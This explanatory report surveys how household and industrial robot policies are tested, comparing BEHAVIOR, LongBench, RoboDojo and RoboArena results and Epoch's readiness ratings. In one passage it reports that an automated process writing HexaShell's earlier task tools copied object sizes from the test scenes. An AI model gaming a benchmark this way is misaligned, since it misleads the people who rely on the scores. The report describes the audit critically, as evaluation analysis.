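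Each activity has a goal written in a formal language called BDDL. As Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Skill*, explain, a goal is a logical combination of conditions that the simulator can check as true or false, for example that a bag of popcorn is inside the microwave or that a radio is on. The robot can meet these conditions in any way it likes. The partial-credit score, called Q, is

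Q = goal conditions that are true at the end / all goal conditions.

If a task can be finished in several acceptable ways, the evaluator scores the robot on the one it came closest to completing. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

*RoboHarness* (2026) reports the results of individual attempts by a model called RoboCoder-27B. The model's scores for putting away Halloween decorations are in sevenths, which fits a goal with seven conditions. In the first attempt the robot met two of them, for a Q of 0.29. Over five attempts it met 2, 2, 5, 7 and 2, or 18 out of 35, so its average Q was 0.51. It met all seven once, so its success rate was 20%.

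| Task | Q in five attempts | Average Q | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting mousetraps | 4/6, 4/6, 5/6, 5/6, 5/6 | 0.77 | 0% |
| Turning on a radio | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Putting away Halloween decorations | 2/7, 2/7, 5/7, 1, 2/7 | 0.51 | 20% |

Setting mousetraps has the highest partial-credit score of the three, although the robot never finished it. Partial credit can distinguish between policies that never finish a task, as in the Toyota study. But it gives every condition the same weight, and damage that the goal doesn't mention doesn't lower the score. The success rate is more useful to a household that wants the whole chore done.

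### The 2025 challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) used 50 of the activities and supplied 10,000 demonstrations, 200 per task, totalling more than 1,200 hours. Only the starting positions of the robot and the relevant objects changed between trials, so the contest tested long sequences of actions much more than adaptation to new homes. Each of the eighteen teams tested its own policy on ten public starting setups per task, and the organisers then ran the top five policies on ten hidden ones. These figures come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

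| Team | Full success, public | Full success, hidden | Q, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 11.2% | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| Comet (NVIDIA) | 14.4% | 11.4% | 0.251 |
| SimpleAI Robot | 14.0% | 10.8% | 0.159 |
| The North Star (Huawei) | 12.8% | 7.6% | 0.120 |
| Embodied Intelligence | 6.2% | 5.2% | 0.095 |

The winner completed 62 of its 500 hidden trials and Comet completed 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eight of the 18 teams completed fewer than 1% of their public trials.

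The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, built its entry on π0.5. According to the team's post *BEHAVIOR Challenge 1st Place*, it removed the language model and gave each of the 50 tasks its own learned code. This suited the contest, but the policy can't follow instructions for other tasks. The team also changed the random noise that π0.5 gradually turns into movement commands. It shaped the noise to match how the robot's joints move together in the demonstrations, which made training more efficient and the movements smoother.

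The model also learned to estimate which stage of a task it had reached, because many moments in a long chore look alike. The demonstrations contained only successful runs, so a robot that missed an object would close its gripper on nothing and carry on. The team added a rule that opened the gripper whenever it closed fully, since that usually meant it was empty, and the robot then often tried again and recovered. Policies trained on a single task never recovered from mistakes, but the one trained on all 50 sometimes picked up an item it had dropped, apparently using skills learned from other tasks.

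Results still varied greatly between tasks, from almost solved to failure in all ten trials. The failures often came from one step that needed very high precision and that even human operators often failed. Other tasks needed a sequence slightly beyond what the model could follow. The tasks lasted 6.6 minutes on average, but the team does not think duration is a fundamental obstacle, because the robot still earned partial credit on long ones. This diagnosis is fairly rough, since the team labelled the causes of failure on only 15 tasks and calls the labels subjective. The team also lacked the computing power to test each of its changes separately, so it can't tell which ones mattered most.

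### The 2026 challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) had 100 tasks and 20,000 demonstrations, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on 4 November. A team from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab took first place, according to 网易's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026).

Several teams have published scores that they measured themselves on the public setups. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a complete system with several models succeeded in 454 of 1,000 trials (45.4%), with a Q of 0.641 and at least one success on 88 of the 100 tasks. A single model from the same project succeeded in 27.2%. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes the ninth-place entry, reports a success rate of 27.3% and a Q of 0.446.

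These figures are much higher than the best public success rate in 2025, which was 14.4%. However, the final ranking uses hidden setups for the top entries (BEHAVIOR Challenge, updates, 2026), and in 2025 four of the five leading teams completed fewer tasks on the hidden setups than on the public ones. The contest also changed between 2025 and 2026 (BEHAVIOR Challenge, *Evaluation and Rules*, 2025 and 2026).

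| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100, including the earlier 50 |
| Demonstrations | 10,000 (over 1,200 hours) | 20,000 (1,950 hours) |
| Time limit | 2 times the human average | 1.5 times the human average |
| Images with every object outlined and labelled | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Exact object positions from the simulator | Allowed in a separate track | Not allowed |
| Robot | R1Pro | Any that the simulator supports |

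The shorter time limit and the loss of labelled images made the 2026 contest harder. The free choice of robot, the additional demonstrations and the new tasks may have made it easier. The average demonstration lasted about seven minutes in 2025 and just under six in the 2026 collection, which suggests that the new tasks are shorter. The simulator also changed during the contest, and *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the second-place entry, includes results from more than one version. The organisers say their tests found no difference in behaviour between the last two main versions.

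*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* makes a closer comparison, between the team's 2025 entry and its new policy on the same 50 tasks. The 2025 entry won that year with a Q of 0.260, and the new policy reached 0.371 despite the tighter rules. This is better evidence of progress than the headline figures, though the improvement is much smaller than a jump from 14% to 45%. The team attributes the gain to longer training, demonstrations from the 50 added tasks, a better model and corrected software errors.

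Its new policy could still fail when an object had moved. In one task, a tray of bacon was on the lower shelf of the fridge in seven of the ten public setups, about 41 centimetres below its position in all 199 training demonstrations. The policy scored zero on all ten setups, including the three where the tray had not moved down, so the lower position was probably only part of the reason.

Some of the gains in 2026 came from letting a language model practise. The ninth-placed team used OpenAI's Astra for 14 tasks that the team's learned policy did badly. Astra had first practised on the training setups, with feedback on which goal conditions it had met. Its Q on these tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy, which added roughly 0.07 to the team's overall score. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) used a similar approach on six tasks that most 2025 entries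 had failed. After 128 practice trials per task, its agents reached an average Q of 0.465, ranging from 0.09 to 1.00 across tasks. Practice gives a system experience of its own mistakes, which the demonstrations do not contain. It is much harder in a real kitchen than in a simulator, which can reset the scene instantly and report which conditions are true.

### LongBench and the limits of memory

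Real robots are needed to check whether robots fail at long tasks for the same reasons outside simulation. For *LongBench*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,000 demonstrations of ten tabletop tasks on a real robot arm and trained six policies on them. They tested each policy ten times on each task and scored the share of steps it completed. The demonstrations average between 24 and 48 seconds, so "long" here means many steps in under a minute, whereas tasks in BEHAVIOR take several minutes.

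In five of the tasks, the current camera image is enough for the policy to choose its next movement. These tasks include stacking blocks, threading a rope and grasping a moving object. The other five require memory, for instance to swap two blocks or to wipe a plate the right number of times.

| Policy | Uses earlier images | Tasks without memory | Tasks with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | 86.3 | 37.3 |
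| Diffusion Policy | No | 51.2 | 21.2 |
| MemoryVLA | Yes | 49.1 | 45.3 |
| SmolVLA | No | 46.6 | 42.6 |
| CronusVLA | Yes | 42.4 | 32.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 32.7 | 16.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains performance on long tasks. The policy π0 scored far higher than the others when everything was visible, but its score fell by more than half when it needed memory. The policies differed most at grasping a moving object, which leaves little time to act. π0 scored 73.3 on this task, and no other policy scored above 13.3.

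Giving a policy access to earlier images did not reliably solve the memory problem. MemoryVLA had the best score for wiping the plate, 82.5 against 65.0 for π0. But on a task that involved hiding a block, SmolVLA scored 55.0 without any memory, while MemoryVLA scored 24.0 and π0 scored zero. On some tasks the policies with memory went wrong in the first few steps, before there was much to remember. The researchers suggest that these policies may store the wrong details or commit too early to a wrong estimate of what has happened, but they did not test this explanation. With only ten trials per task, each score is also very uncertain. The drop for π0 is still large enough to be convincing, but the order of the policies in the middle of the table could easily be due to chance.

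### What happens when each skill gets its own test

If a robot can't open the microwave, a test of the whole task doesn't show whether it could have put the popcorn in and switched it on. To test such steps separately, Ma and colleagues divided the 10,000 demonstrations from the 2025 challenge into 235,492 short skills, such as opening a door or pouring, averaging 16.6 seconds each. For each test, they restore the simulator to the moment just before the human operator began the skill. The policy then has twice as long as the operator took, and a BDDL condition determines whether it has succeeded.

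Even with this help, π0.5 completed only 48.4% of the skills and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 only 42.5%. Both did well at moving to a place, releasing an object and sweeping a surface. They were worst at actions that need precise contact, such as opening lids, closing doors, pouring and picking up objects. Since the two policies had similar weaknesses, better data on a few skills might improve both.

A demonstration contains between 23 and 24 skills on average. If each had an independent 48% chance of success, a policy would complete such a task about once in 25 million attempts, yet the 2025 winner, also built on π0.5, completed one in eight. This is probably because some tasks have few or easy steps, and because in a full run the robot can retry or reach the goal in a different way. Multiplying average success rates for individual skills therefore predicts success on a real job poorly.

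The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same policy. On washing a baseball cap and cooking hot dogs, one version of π0.5 had a Q of zero, but it completed 80% and 69% of the individual skills. A few early failures had blocked the rest of each task, so the zeros alone could make the policy look useless for these jobs. The skill scores could make it look too capable, because each skill starts from the tidy situation that a human operator left behind. They leave out the effects of the robot's own earlier mistakes, which are much of what makes long tasks hard, and they don't test whether the robot can choose the next step.

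A skill can also be much harder in one task than in another. The same model, fine-tuned on 12 of the tasks, opened doors successfully 78% of the time when cooking hot dogs but 9% of the time when making microwave popcorn.

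## Testing robots on new objects, places and tasks

A policy that opens doors well in one simulated chore can open them badly in another, so a success rate from one setting may not apply elsewhere. Generalisation means success with objects, places, instructions or tasks that were not in the training data. No single score can fully describe it, because some changes lower success rates much more than others. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that, in simulated tests, π0.5 succeeded 97% of the time when the lighting changed but only 42% when the robot started in a different pose.

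### Six kinds of change

A test of generalisation counts only if the thing it treats as new really was absent from training.

| What is new | Example | What must stay out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A mug in another spot or at another angle | Demonstrations with the mug at or very near the test positions |
| Object | A mug of another shape | Every recording of the test mugs, from any robot |
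| Room | A kitchen in another home | Every recording from that home |
| Wording | "Clear the table" instead of "put the cups away" | The test sentences and close paraphrases |
| Robot body | A longer arm or a different gripper | Recordings of that robot, or at least of that robot doing the task |
| Whole task | Packing a suitcase | Demonstrations of the task under any name, practice runs and written hints |

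New positions are the mildest of these changes, yet X-VLA's success rate on LIBERO fell from 98% to 22% when the target object was moved a few centimetres. Testers should therefore report how far each test position is from the nearest demonstrated position.

Objects and rooms used in a test may already have appeared, unnoticed, in the policy's pretraining data or in recordings from another robot. Similarly, NVIDIA points out that when a policy is trained and tested in the same simulated environment, a high score shows only that it memorised the setup.

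A test of how well a robot handles wording needs new sentences. Otherwise a model can do well by memorising a fixed list, as the text-blind model in the 2026 benchmark audit did on LIBERO. The scene must also allow at least two possible tasks. If the only object on the table is a cup, a policy that ignores the instruction will probably pick up the cup anyway.

A model tested on a new robot body may already have learned the task from other robots. π0.7, for example, had learned folding this way before it folded a T-shirt on industrial arms. The test showed that a known skill can transfer to another body. That is useful to a buyer, but it is easier than learning the skill from scratch.

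New tasks are the hardest to define, because almost every task shares some movements with others. RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, handles this by separating single-step tasks from combinations of steps, and familiar combinations from new ones. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard results in which the policy from *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) completed 80% of the single-step tasks, 57% of the familiar combinations and 32% of the new ones.

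Some of that last drop could be because the new combinations are harder. Results from LEAP, which learned from neither group, help to separate the effect of difficulty from that of novelty. In LEAP, a language model writes down the conditions that a valid movement must meet, and a separate program finds such a movement and checks it before the robot moves. LEAP scored 90.5% on the familiar combinations and 84.0% on the new ones. The new combinations therefore seem slightly harder, but most of the Xiaomi policy's 25-point drop probably comes from their being new to it.

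Even a small test can include a separate score for each kind of change. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) describes a real-robot test with 19 entries that gives 20 points each to positions, objects, instructions, new combinations and unseen tasks. A buyer whose stock changes weekly in an otherwise unchanging warehouse can look at the object score rather than the total.

### Three ways to organise a real-robot test

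A laboratory that tests its own robot in many places can't easily show that its results are comparable with anyone else's. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) describes three aims that are hard to combine: physical realism, access for many laboratories, and assurance that everyone did the same task with the same objects and reported it accurately. Simulation lacks realism, competitions limit access because teams must travel to one place at one time, and standard object sets don't provide the assurance because laboratories use them unsupervised.

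ManipulationNet tries to achieve all three by sending laboratories kits of standard objects. The laboratories run the tasks on their own robots whenever they like. Software on the laboratory's computer gives the task instructions during the trial and sends the results to a central server, and a committee scores all entries by the same rules. Some tasks test physical skills, such as putting a peg in a hole or arranging cables, and others test reasoning with objects that are easy to handle. Teams don't have to travel, but every laboratory needs a kit and someone has to review every entry. Because each team uses its own robot, scores don't separate the effect of the arm from that of the software. Teams can also practise with the kit, so it is better for testing skill than for testing how robots handle new objects.

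*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that also standardizes the robot, using stations that keep the arms, cameras, lights and table in the same relative positions. A policy can run on its developer's server, which receives the camera images and sends back movement commands. Staff reset the scene with an image overlay, as in the Toyota study, and three people who don't know which policy they are watching then score the recording.

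A full RoboDojo test of 180 real trials takes 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds per trial including the reset. At that pace, the 300 trials needed to establish 99% reliability on a single task would take about five and a half hours. RoboChallenge, an earlier benchmark with 30 tabletop tasks, also gives developers remote access to the organisers' robots. Stations like these make policies easy to compare, but they stay in the same room, so they can't test how well a policy works in a new one.

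RoboArena gives up fixed tasks altogether. In the version that Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe, evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm on a movable table. For each comparison:

1. A central server picks two policies at random and does not tell the evaluator which they are.
2. The evaluator arranges any scene and writes any instruction.
3. Both policies attempt the task, one after the other, from closely matched starting positions.
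4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing.

Developers can't train on these tests because the evaluators invent them after the policies are trained. The team ranked seven policies using 612 paired comparisons, then checked the ranking by running every policy on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The paired comparisons came closer to the ranking from all the trials than a conventional test at one site did with the same number of trials.

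RoboArena relies on volunteers to compare robot policies. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams did not finish their assigned comparisons, and that RoboArena now marks policies with few results.

### How paired preferences become a ranking

Counting wins would be unfair, because one policy may have met weaker opponents than another. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a positive strength θ. In the form that *RobotArena ∞* uses, the chance that an evaluator prefers policy A to policy B is

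P(A preferred to B) = θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B).

Suppose evaluators prefer A to B in 30 of 40 comparisons and B to C in 20 of 30. The first result makes A three times as strong as B, since 3/(3 + 1) is 75%, and the second makes B twice as strong as C. If C has a strength of 1, B has 2 and A has 6. The model predicts that evaluators would prefer A to C in 6/7 of comparisons, or 86%, even though nobody has compared them. Real results are rarely this consistent, so a program looks for the strengths that make the recorded preferences most likely.

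This simple version assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, whereas RoboArena's evaluators choose their own tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore let the model sort the comparisons into T groups of tasks and estimate how difficult each group is:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ ν_t × s_A,t × (1 − s_B,t), summed over the groups t = 1 to T

with s_A,t = σ(α_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t).

Here ν_t is the share of comparisons in group t, and s_A,t is roughly the chance that A does well on that group. This chance rises with A's general ability α_A and its aptitude ψ_A,t for tasks in the group, and falls with their difficulty τ_t. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. The program estimates all these values from the preferences alone, so nobody has to label the tasks.

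The extra terms matter because very easy and very hard tasks give little information about whether A or B is better. If A does well on 60% of the tasks in a group and B on 40%, exactly one of them does well in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of comparisons. If the figures are 95% and 90%, that happens in only 14% of comparisons.

A ranking also can't show whether the best policy works well, since the top policy could still fail nine times in ten. At one point, a model from the Chinese company Spirit was competing for first place on RoboArena, though based on few results. On RoboDojo's real tasks, the company's Spirit v1.5 completed one trial in 180. The two tests used different robots and tasks, so both results can be correct, but only the second gives a buyer an idea of how often the robot would fail.

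### RoboDojo's results in July 2026

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, all for two-armed robots. For the simulated tasks, the organisers supplied about 21 hours of recordings: 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks, plus 100 recordings of simple movements in varied scenes. The other eight tasks, called Open, had no demonstrations, although the skills they need appear elsewhere in the data. The organisers trained and tested 30 policies, in most cases three versions of each, with 50 trials per task and version. Chen and colleagues published the results as they stood on 3 July.

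| Group | Tasks | What makes it hard | Best policy | Expert teleoperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects in half the trials | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 8 | Small errors cause failure, as when inserting tubes | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long-Horizon | 8 | Many dependent steps | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 6 | Important information is no longer visible | 12.1% | 74.3% |
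| Open | 8 | No demonstrations of the task | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| Best overall average | 42 | | 8.8% | 76.0% |

Four different policies led the five groups. The best policy overall, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, completed 8.8% of trials on average, while people controlling the same simulated robot completed 76%.

In the Generalization group, Hy-Embodied's partial-credit score fell from 22.0 in familiar scenes to 1.6 in changed ones, and π0.5's fell from 20.9 to 5.8. Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with extra training in three-dimensional perception, had the highest score in changed scenes, at 7.0. The organisers changed the background, lighting, clutter and objects together, so these scores can't show which change caused the drops.

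The 18 real-world tasks, such as hanging mugs, capping a pen and inserting a charger, are split evenly among three robot models. The policies could train on 100 demonstrations of each task on the same robot, about an hour of data, so neither the robot nor the task was new to them. Each of ten policies attempted every task ten times. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 trials (12.8%), while the teleoperators succeeded every time. Nearly half of π0.5's successes came from stacking bowls and standing up bottles, and it failed every attempt at seven tasks.

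Variation between runs was too small to explain the low figure. When the organisers ran the whole test three times for π0.5 and two other policies, each policy's overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. The simulated ranking sometimes differed greatly from the real one. For example, InternVLA-A1 came 17th of 30 in simulation but second of ten on real robots. However, the simulated and real tasks were different, so this comparison is not a direct test of the simulator.

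Neither test included the closed models of leading companies, such as π0.7 or the models that Figure and Sunday use in homes. Developers must release the trained model and its code to get a verified place on the leaderboard. The July results therefore describe openly available policies trained on a modest amount of data, and may understate what the best robots could do at the time.

### What the teleoperators' success shows

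The teleoperators on the real stations used the same arms and grippers as the policies, under the same task constraints, and never failed. The motors, joints and grippers must therefore be good enough for these 18 tasks, and most of the policies' failures must come from control software. The organisers' observations support this. In simulation, many policies carried on with the insertion movement after the robot failed to line up a key. On the real robots, several policies made jerky or repeated movements, and one moved so erratically that staff had to watch it closely.

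This argument applies only to the tasks the organisers chose. It does not show that a two-fingered gripper could button a shirt, or that the arms would survive a year of work. Each operator also had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped to record the training data, so 100% measures what the hardware allows, not what an ordinary operator would achieve. An operator who can see the table directly may also have better information than the robot's three cameras provide, so some of the gap could come from sensing.

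The simulated results are harder to interpret because expert operators, using virtual-reality controls and working under the same time limits as the policies, failed in 24% of trials overall and 36% of precision trials. Their 76% success rate shows that most of the tasks are possible, but some policies have since exceeded it, so it is not an upper limit.

### The leaderboard since July

Scores in simulation rose quickly in the autumn, mainly because developers began to use general language models as robot controllers. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), the RoboDojo team had GPT-6 Astra, which had no robot training, direct the robot's grippers. It completed 22.5% of trials, compared with 19.3% for the highest-scoring trained policy on the leaderboard on 10 September. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results of 30 October, and the top official entry was the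 same when Fan and colleagues consulted the leaderboard on 3 November.

| System | How it works | All tasks | Open tasks | Who ran the trials | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, July | Learned policy | 8.8% | 0.6% | Organisers | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Language model choosing gripper positions | 22.5% | 31.0% | Organisers | *An Unexpected Robot Policy* |
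| WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, October | Learned policy | 35.0% | 19.6% | Organisers | Gao and colleagues |
| Q0-Preview, October | Agent with a planner | 68.9% | 75.0% | Organisers | Gao and colleagues |
| LEAP, November | Language model stating conditions | 73.8% | 70.0% | Developers | Fan and colleagues |
| HexaShell, October | Language model writing code | 85.0% | 79.2% | Developers | Gao and colleagues |
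| Expert teleoperators, July | People | 76.0% | 79.8% | Organisers | Chen and colleagues |

HexaShell uses the same GPT-6 Astra that scored 22.5% on its own, but gives it 14 general tools. One tool outlines an object that the model names, another works out the object's position from several cameras, and a third moves the arm and can check a movement first. With the 14 tools alone, the success rate was 69.9%. Adding about a page of notes per task, based on earlier practice runs, raised it to 85.0%.

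Because of the notes, most of the tasks were not entirely new. The Open tasks had no notes, so the 79.2% rate on them is better evidence of generalisation. It is about equal to the teleoperators' rate. In July, the best result from a learned policy was 1.7%. The rise in four months is very large, but Gao and colleagues ran the trials themselves and used fewer than the official test does.

The team's previous system shows how details of a test can end up in a robot's program. An automated process wrote about 78,000 lines of task-specific tools for that system. An audit found that the tools for seven tasks contained object sizes copied from the test scenes, so the robot did not have to measure those objects itself.

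The simulation also pauses while HexaShell's model computes its next action, whereas a real conveyor belt would keep moving. In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) timed an agent that wrote its code while stacking five real blocks, and the model's reasoning took 10.6 of the 13.7 minutes. They also tried letting language models practise on the robot and write a finished program in advance. That program stacked the blocks in about three minutes, and the same approach scored about 84% on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. The approach requires practice on each task, so these results are little evidence of how the robot would handle a new one.

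Progress on RoboDojo's real tasks has been slower. *SLA* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 reached 33.9% after further training in spatial perception, and describes this as the best result so far. LEAP, HexaShell and PyRUA-REAL also ran on real robots, but on tasks their developers chose. HexaShell succeeded in 76 of 90 trials on nine tasks, such as stacking blocks and separating pens from soft toys.

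### New homes and the "Robot Olympics"

Physical Intelligence has had much better results in settings that look harder than a laboratory table. For its 2025 paper on π0.5, it collected data with mobile two-armed robots in about 104 homes and then tested the policy in other homes. The chores included putting dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket, and making a bed.

The company also varied the number of training homes and, as a control, trained a policy on data from the test homes themselves. Results improved as the number of training homes grew, and the policy trained on all 104 did about as well as the control. The control helps separate the effect of unfamiliar homes from the difficulty of the chores. The similar scores suggest that unfamiliar homes were no longer the main obstacle for these chores.

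The test covered new rooms and objects but not new tasks, since the training data included the same chores in other homes. The results were partial-credit scores, not success rates. π0.7 has since been tested on chores for which it had no task-specific training.

Physical Intelligence averaged about 52% success on its versions of the "Robot Olympics", a set of household challenges written by Holson. Because an outsider wrote the list, it was harder for the company to pick only tasks its robots already did well. But the company fine-tuned its model on demonstrations of the tasks, so the 52% does not measure how well the robot would do a chore that nobody had demonstrated.

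### How both sets of results can be true

The SLA study offers the clearest comparison, because it tested two models both on RoboDojo and on real tasks of the team's own choosing.

| Model | RoboDojo's 18 real tasks | Eight real conditions chosen by the SLA team |
|---|---|---|
| SLA | 33.9% | 83.8% |
| π0.5 | 12.8% | 59.8% |

Each model's success rate was nearly 50 points higher on the team's own tests, though SLA was ahead on both sets of tests. The choice of tasks, the training for them and the way the trials were run could all have contributed to the difference between the two sets of results.

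Task choice alone can produce a gap of this size. On RoboDojo, π0.5 stacked bowls in six of ten trials and stood up bottles in five of ten, but never managed to insert the charger. Someone who tested only bowls and bottles could truthfully report a success rate of 55%. RoboDojo's organisers chose challenging tasks with narrow tolerances and several steps. Inserting a charger requires lining it up with its socket to within a few millimetres, far more precision than putting a plate in a sink.

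Results also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. RoboDojo gave each real task about an hour of demonstrations, an eighth of what Physical Intelligence used for turning a sock inside out. Models also differ in how much data they need. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026), a system controlled by a language model went from 35.7% to 47.2% on RoboDojo's simulated tasks after a single demonstration of each. GEN-1.5, a newer robot model, can also learn from one demonstration. If learning from one demonstration becomes common, a fixed limit on training data will affect results less.

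Whoever sets the test can also raise or lower the score. A company can leave out tasks that go badly, move a camera or record more data where its robot struggles. Independent organisers have no reason to do that, but they may not know how to get the best performance from each of 30 policies. For example, they could easily miss the number of commands π0.5 carries out before processing new camera images, a setting that made a large difference on LIBERO.

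The July results are therefore a fair estimate of how well an open policy will work for someone who downloads it, records an hour of demonstrations and attempts a fiddly task. Physical Intelligence's results better indicate what its own engineers can achieve on a chore they have prepared for. There is still very little evidence of how well closed models perform on tasks their makers did not choose. RoboDojo's remote system would let a company run such a test without handing over its model, but would list the result separately from the verified entries.

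## Judging whether a robot is ready for paid work

A robot that does well in a test may still not be worth paying for if it works slowly, costs too much or often needs someone's help. Rivière and Denain considered these factors in February 2026, when they rated how ready robots were for 14 tasks. For each task they judged the best robot of any shape, excluding machines that follow a script or that a person steers.

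### Epoch AI's five stages

Epoch rates each task on four criteria: reliability, speed compared with a person, cost (including practical limits on how the robot operates), and generalisation to new places and objects, which it calls "transfer". It then assigns the task to one of five stages.

| Stage | What robots have shown | Tasks at this stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
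| Significant limits in the laboratory | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants, taking out the rubbish, connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects |
| Validated in the laboratory | Most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom, sorting packages on a conveyor belt |
| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or with limited duties | Delivering food, transporting a person through a building |
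| Production deployment | Commercial work with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality | Picking warehouse goods, underwater inspection |

The ratings depend heavily on how Rivière and Denain define each task. They define cooking as making a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and learning similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Robots had already made an omelette and a peanut butter sandwich, so a narrower definition would have put cooking at a higher stage. Furniture assembly is further from being solved under any definition. The best robot they found held planks in position while a person drove all the screws.

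Laundry shows the same effect. DYNA's robots were already folding towels for paying customers in February, but the task also included T-shirts, trousers, sheets and sweaters, and no robot was folding that whole range commercially.

Some ratings also rest on indirect evidence. Rivière and Denain found no official reliability figures for underwater robots, so they inferred from several years of commercial use that reliability was well above 99%. Actual reliability could be lower, because a robot that replaces an expensive team of divers could pay for itself even if it failed fairly often.

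### Why moving about came first

Three of the four tasks in the top two stages mainly involve moving from one place to another. Rivière and Denain explain that these tasks tolerate larger errors than handling objects does. A robot can safely cross a room ten centimetres off course, but an error that size would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. A moving robot also has no contact forces to control, and its skills transfer more reliably from simulation to reality. If it gets into difficulty, it can often stop and wait, while a mistake in handling an object, such as dropping a glass, may be impossible to undo.

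Robots also still have trouble moving around. Robot food delivery was still in the pilot stage in February because the robots worked only in small zones of a few cities, and wheeled ones sometimes got stuck in the middle of the road.

Warehouse picking is the one handling task in production, mainly because a company can arrange a warehouse around its robot. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, takes goods from standard storage units in an area without people. Nobody can rearrange a customer's home to that degree, so a household robot must be much better at applying its skills in unfamiliar settings to be useful.

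### What has changed since February

There is a good case that laundry folding has now reached the pilot stage, which Epoch defines as real work within a limited scope. Sunday's Memo robot spent weeks folding clothes in people's homes, though the evidence comes from the company's own figures.

Robots now tidy bedrooms faster, but the task probably still belongs in the same readiness category. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids tidy a bedroom in under two minutes. They hang up clothes, take out rubbish and make the bed together, each using its own cameras to work out what the other is doing. The demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed were so slow that companies often sped up the footage, by as much as ten times. But Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes is too low for a household to rely on.

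The assessment of kitchen cleaning has not changed either. Sacra's *Figure AI*, a profile for investors, describes a robot that loads a dishwasher in four minutes without help, but Epoch's definition also requires the same system to put clean items away and clear debris from the cooking surfaces. No robot in the February review had removed a rubbish bag from an indoor bin. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can change a bin bag, but taking out the rubbish also requires carrying the bag to an outdoor bin.

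### Evidence from warehouses and factories

Most reports from working sites come from companies with something to sell. The main exceptions are counts from customers, such as BMW's figures for its 2025 humanoid pilot, which Salvador reports. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) compares the public claims of Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit humanoid, with the company's filings and its customers' statements. The newest figures for Stretch come from Henry-Fellows's *US autonomous robot passes 50 million boxes unloaded* (2026), and those for Xiaomi's factory robots come from Maxam's *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (2026).

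| Robot and job | Reported result | Who supplied the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch, unloading boxes | 50 million boxes by December 2026 | Trade press | Henry-Fellows |
| DYNA, folding towels | Over 200,000 in three months, 99% of acceptable quality | Seller | Rivière and Denain |
| Humanoids at CATL, plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% success at human speed | CATL, the user | Rivière and Denain |
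| Xiaomi humanoids, sorting car parts | 98% success in July, up from 90.2% in March | Xiaomi, maker and user | Maxam |
| Figure 02 at BMW, loading sheet metal for welding | Over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours | BMW, the customer | Salvador |
| Digit at GXO, moving plastic bins (totes) | Over 100,000 totes since 2024 | GXO, the customer | Nexithon Technologies |
| Digit at GXO | About 98% accuracy "while on-task" | Seller | Nexithon Technologies |

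The evidence is strongest for robots with one narrow job. Vulcan handles each item at close to human speed and calls a person in the rare cases it can't manage. Stretch appears to unload faster than people, at an estimated price of $300,000 to $500,000. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain put reliability in such warehouses above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. Over 50 million boxes, 99% reliability would mean about 500,000 failures, compared with 50,000 at 99.9%. A running total of boxes handled doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

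DYNA's 99% acceptance rate implies about 2,000 rejected towels in three months, or 22 a day across ten clients. Someone can refold a rejected towel, but a badly seated connector in a battery pack could cost far more, so the same percentage is less reassuring at CATL. If a pack had ten connectors and each had an independent 99% chance of going in correctly, about one pack in ten would have a badly seated connector. The work is still impressive, because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. In one laboratory study, a robot inserted every rigid connector correctly but took 27 seconds for each.

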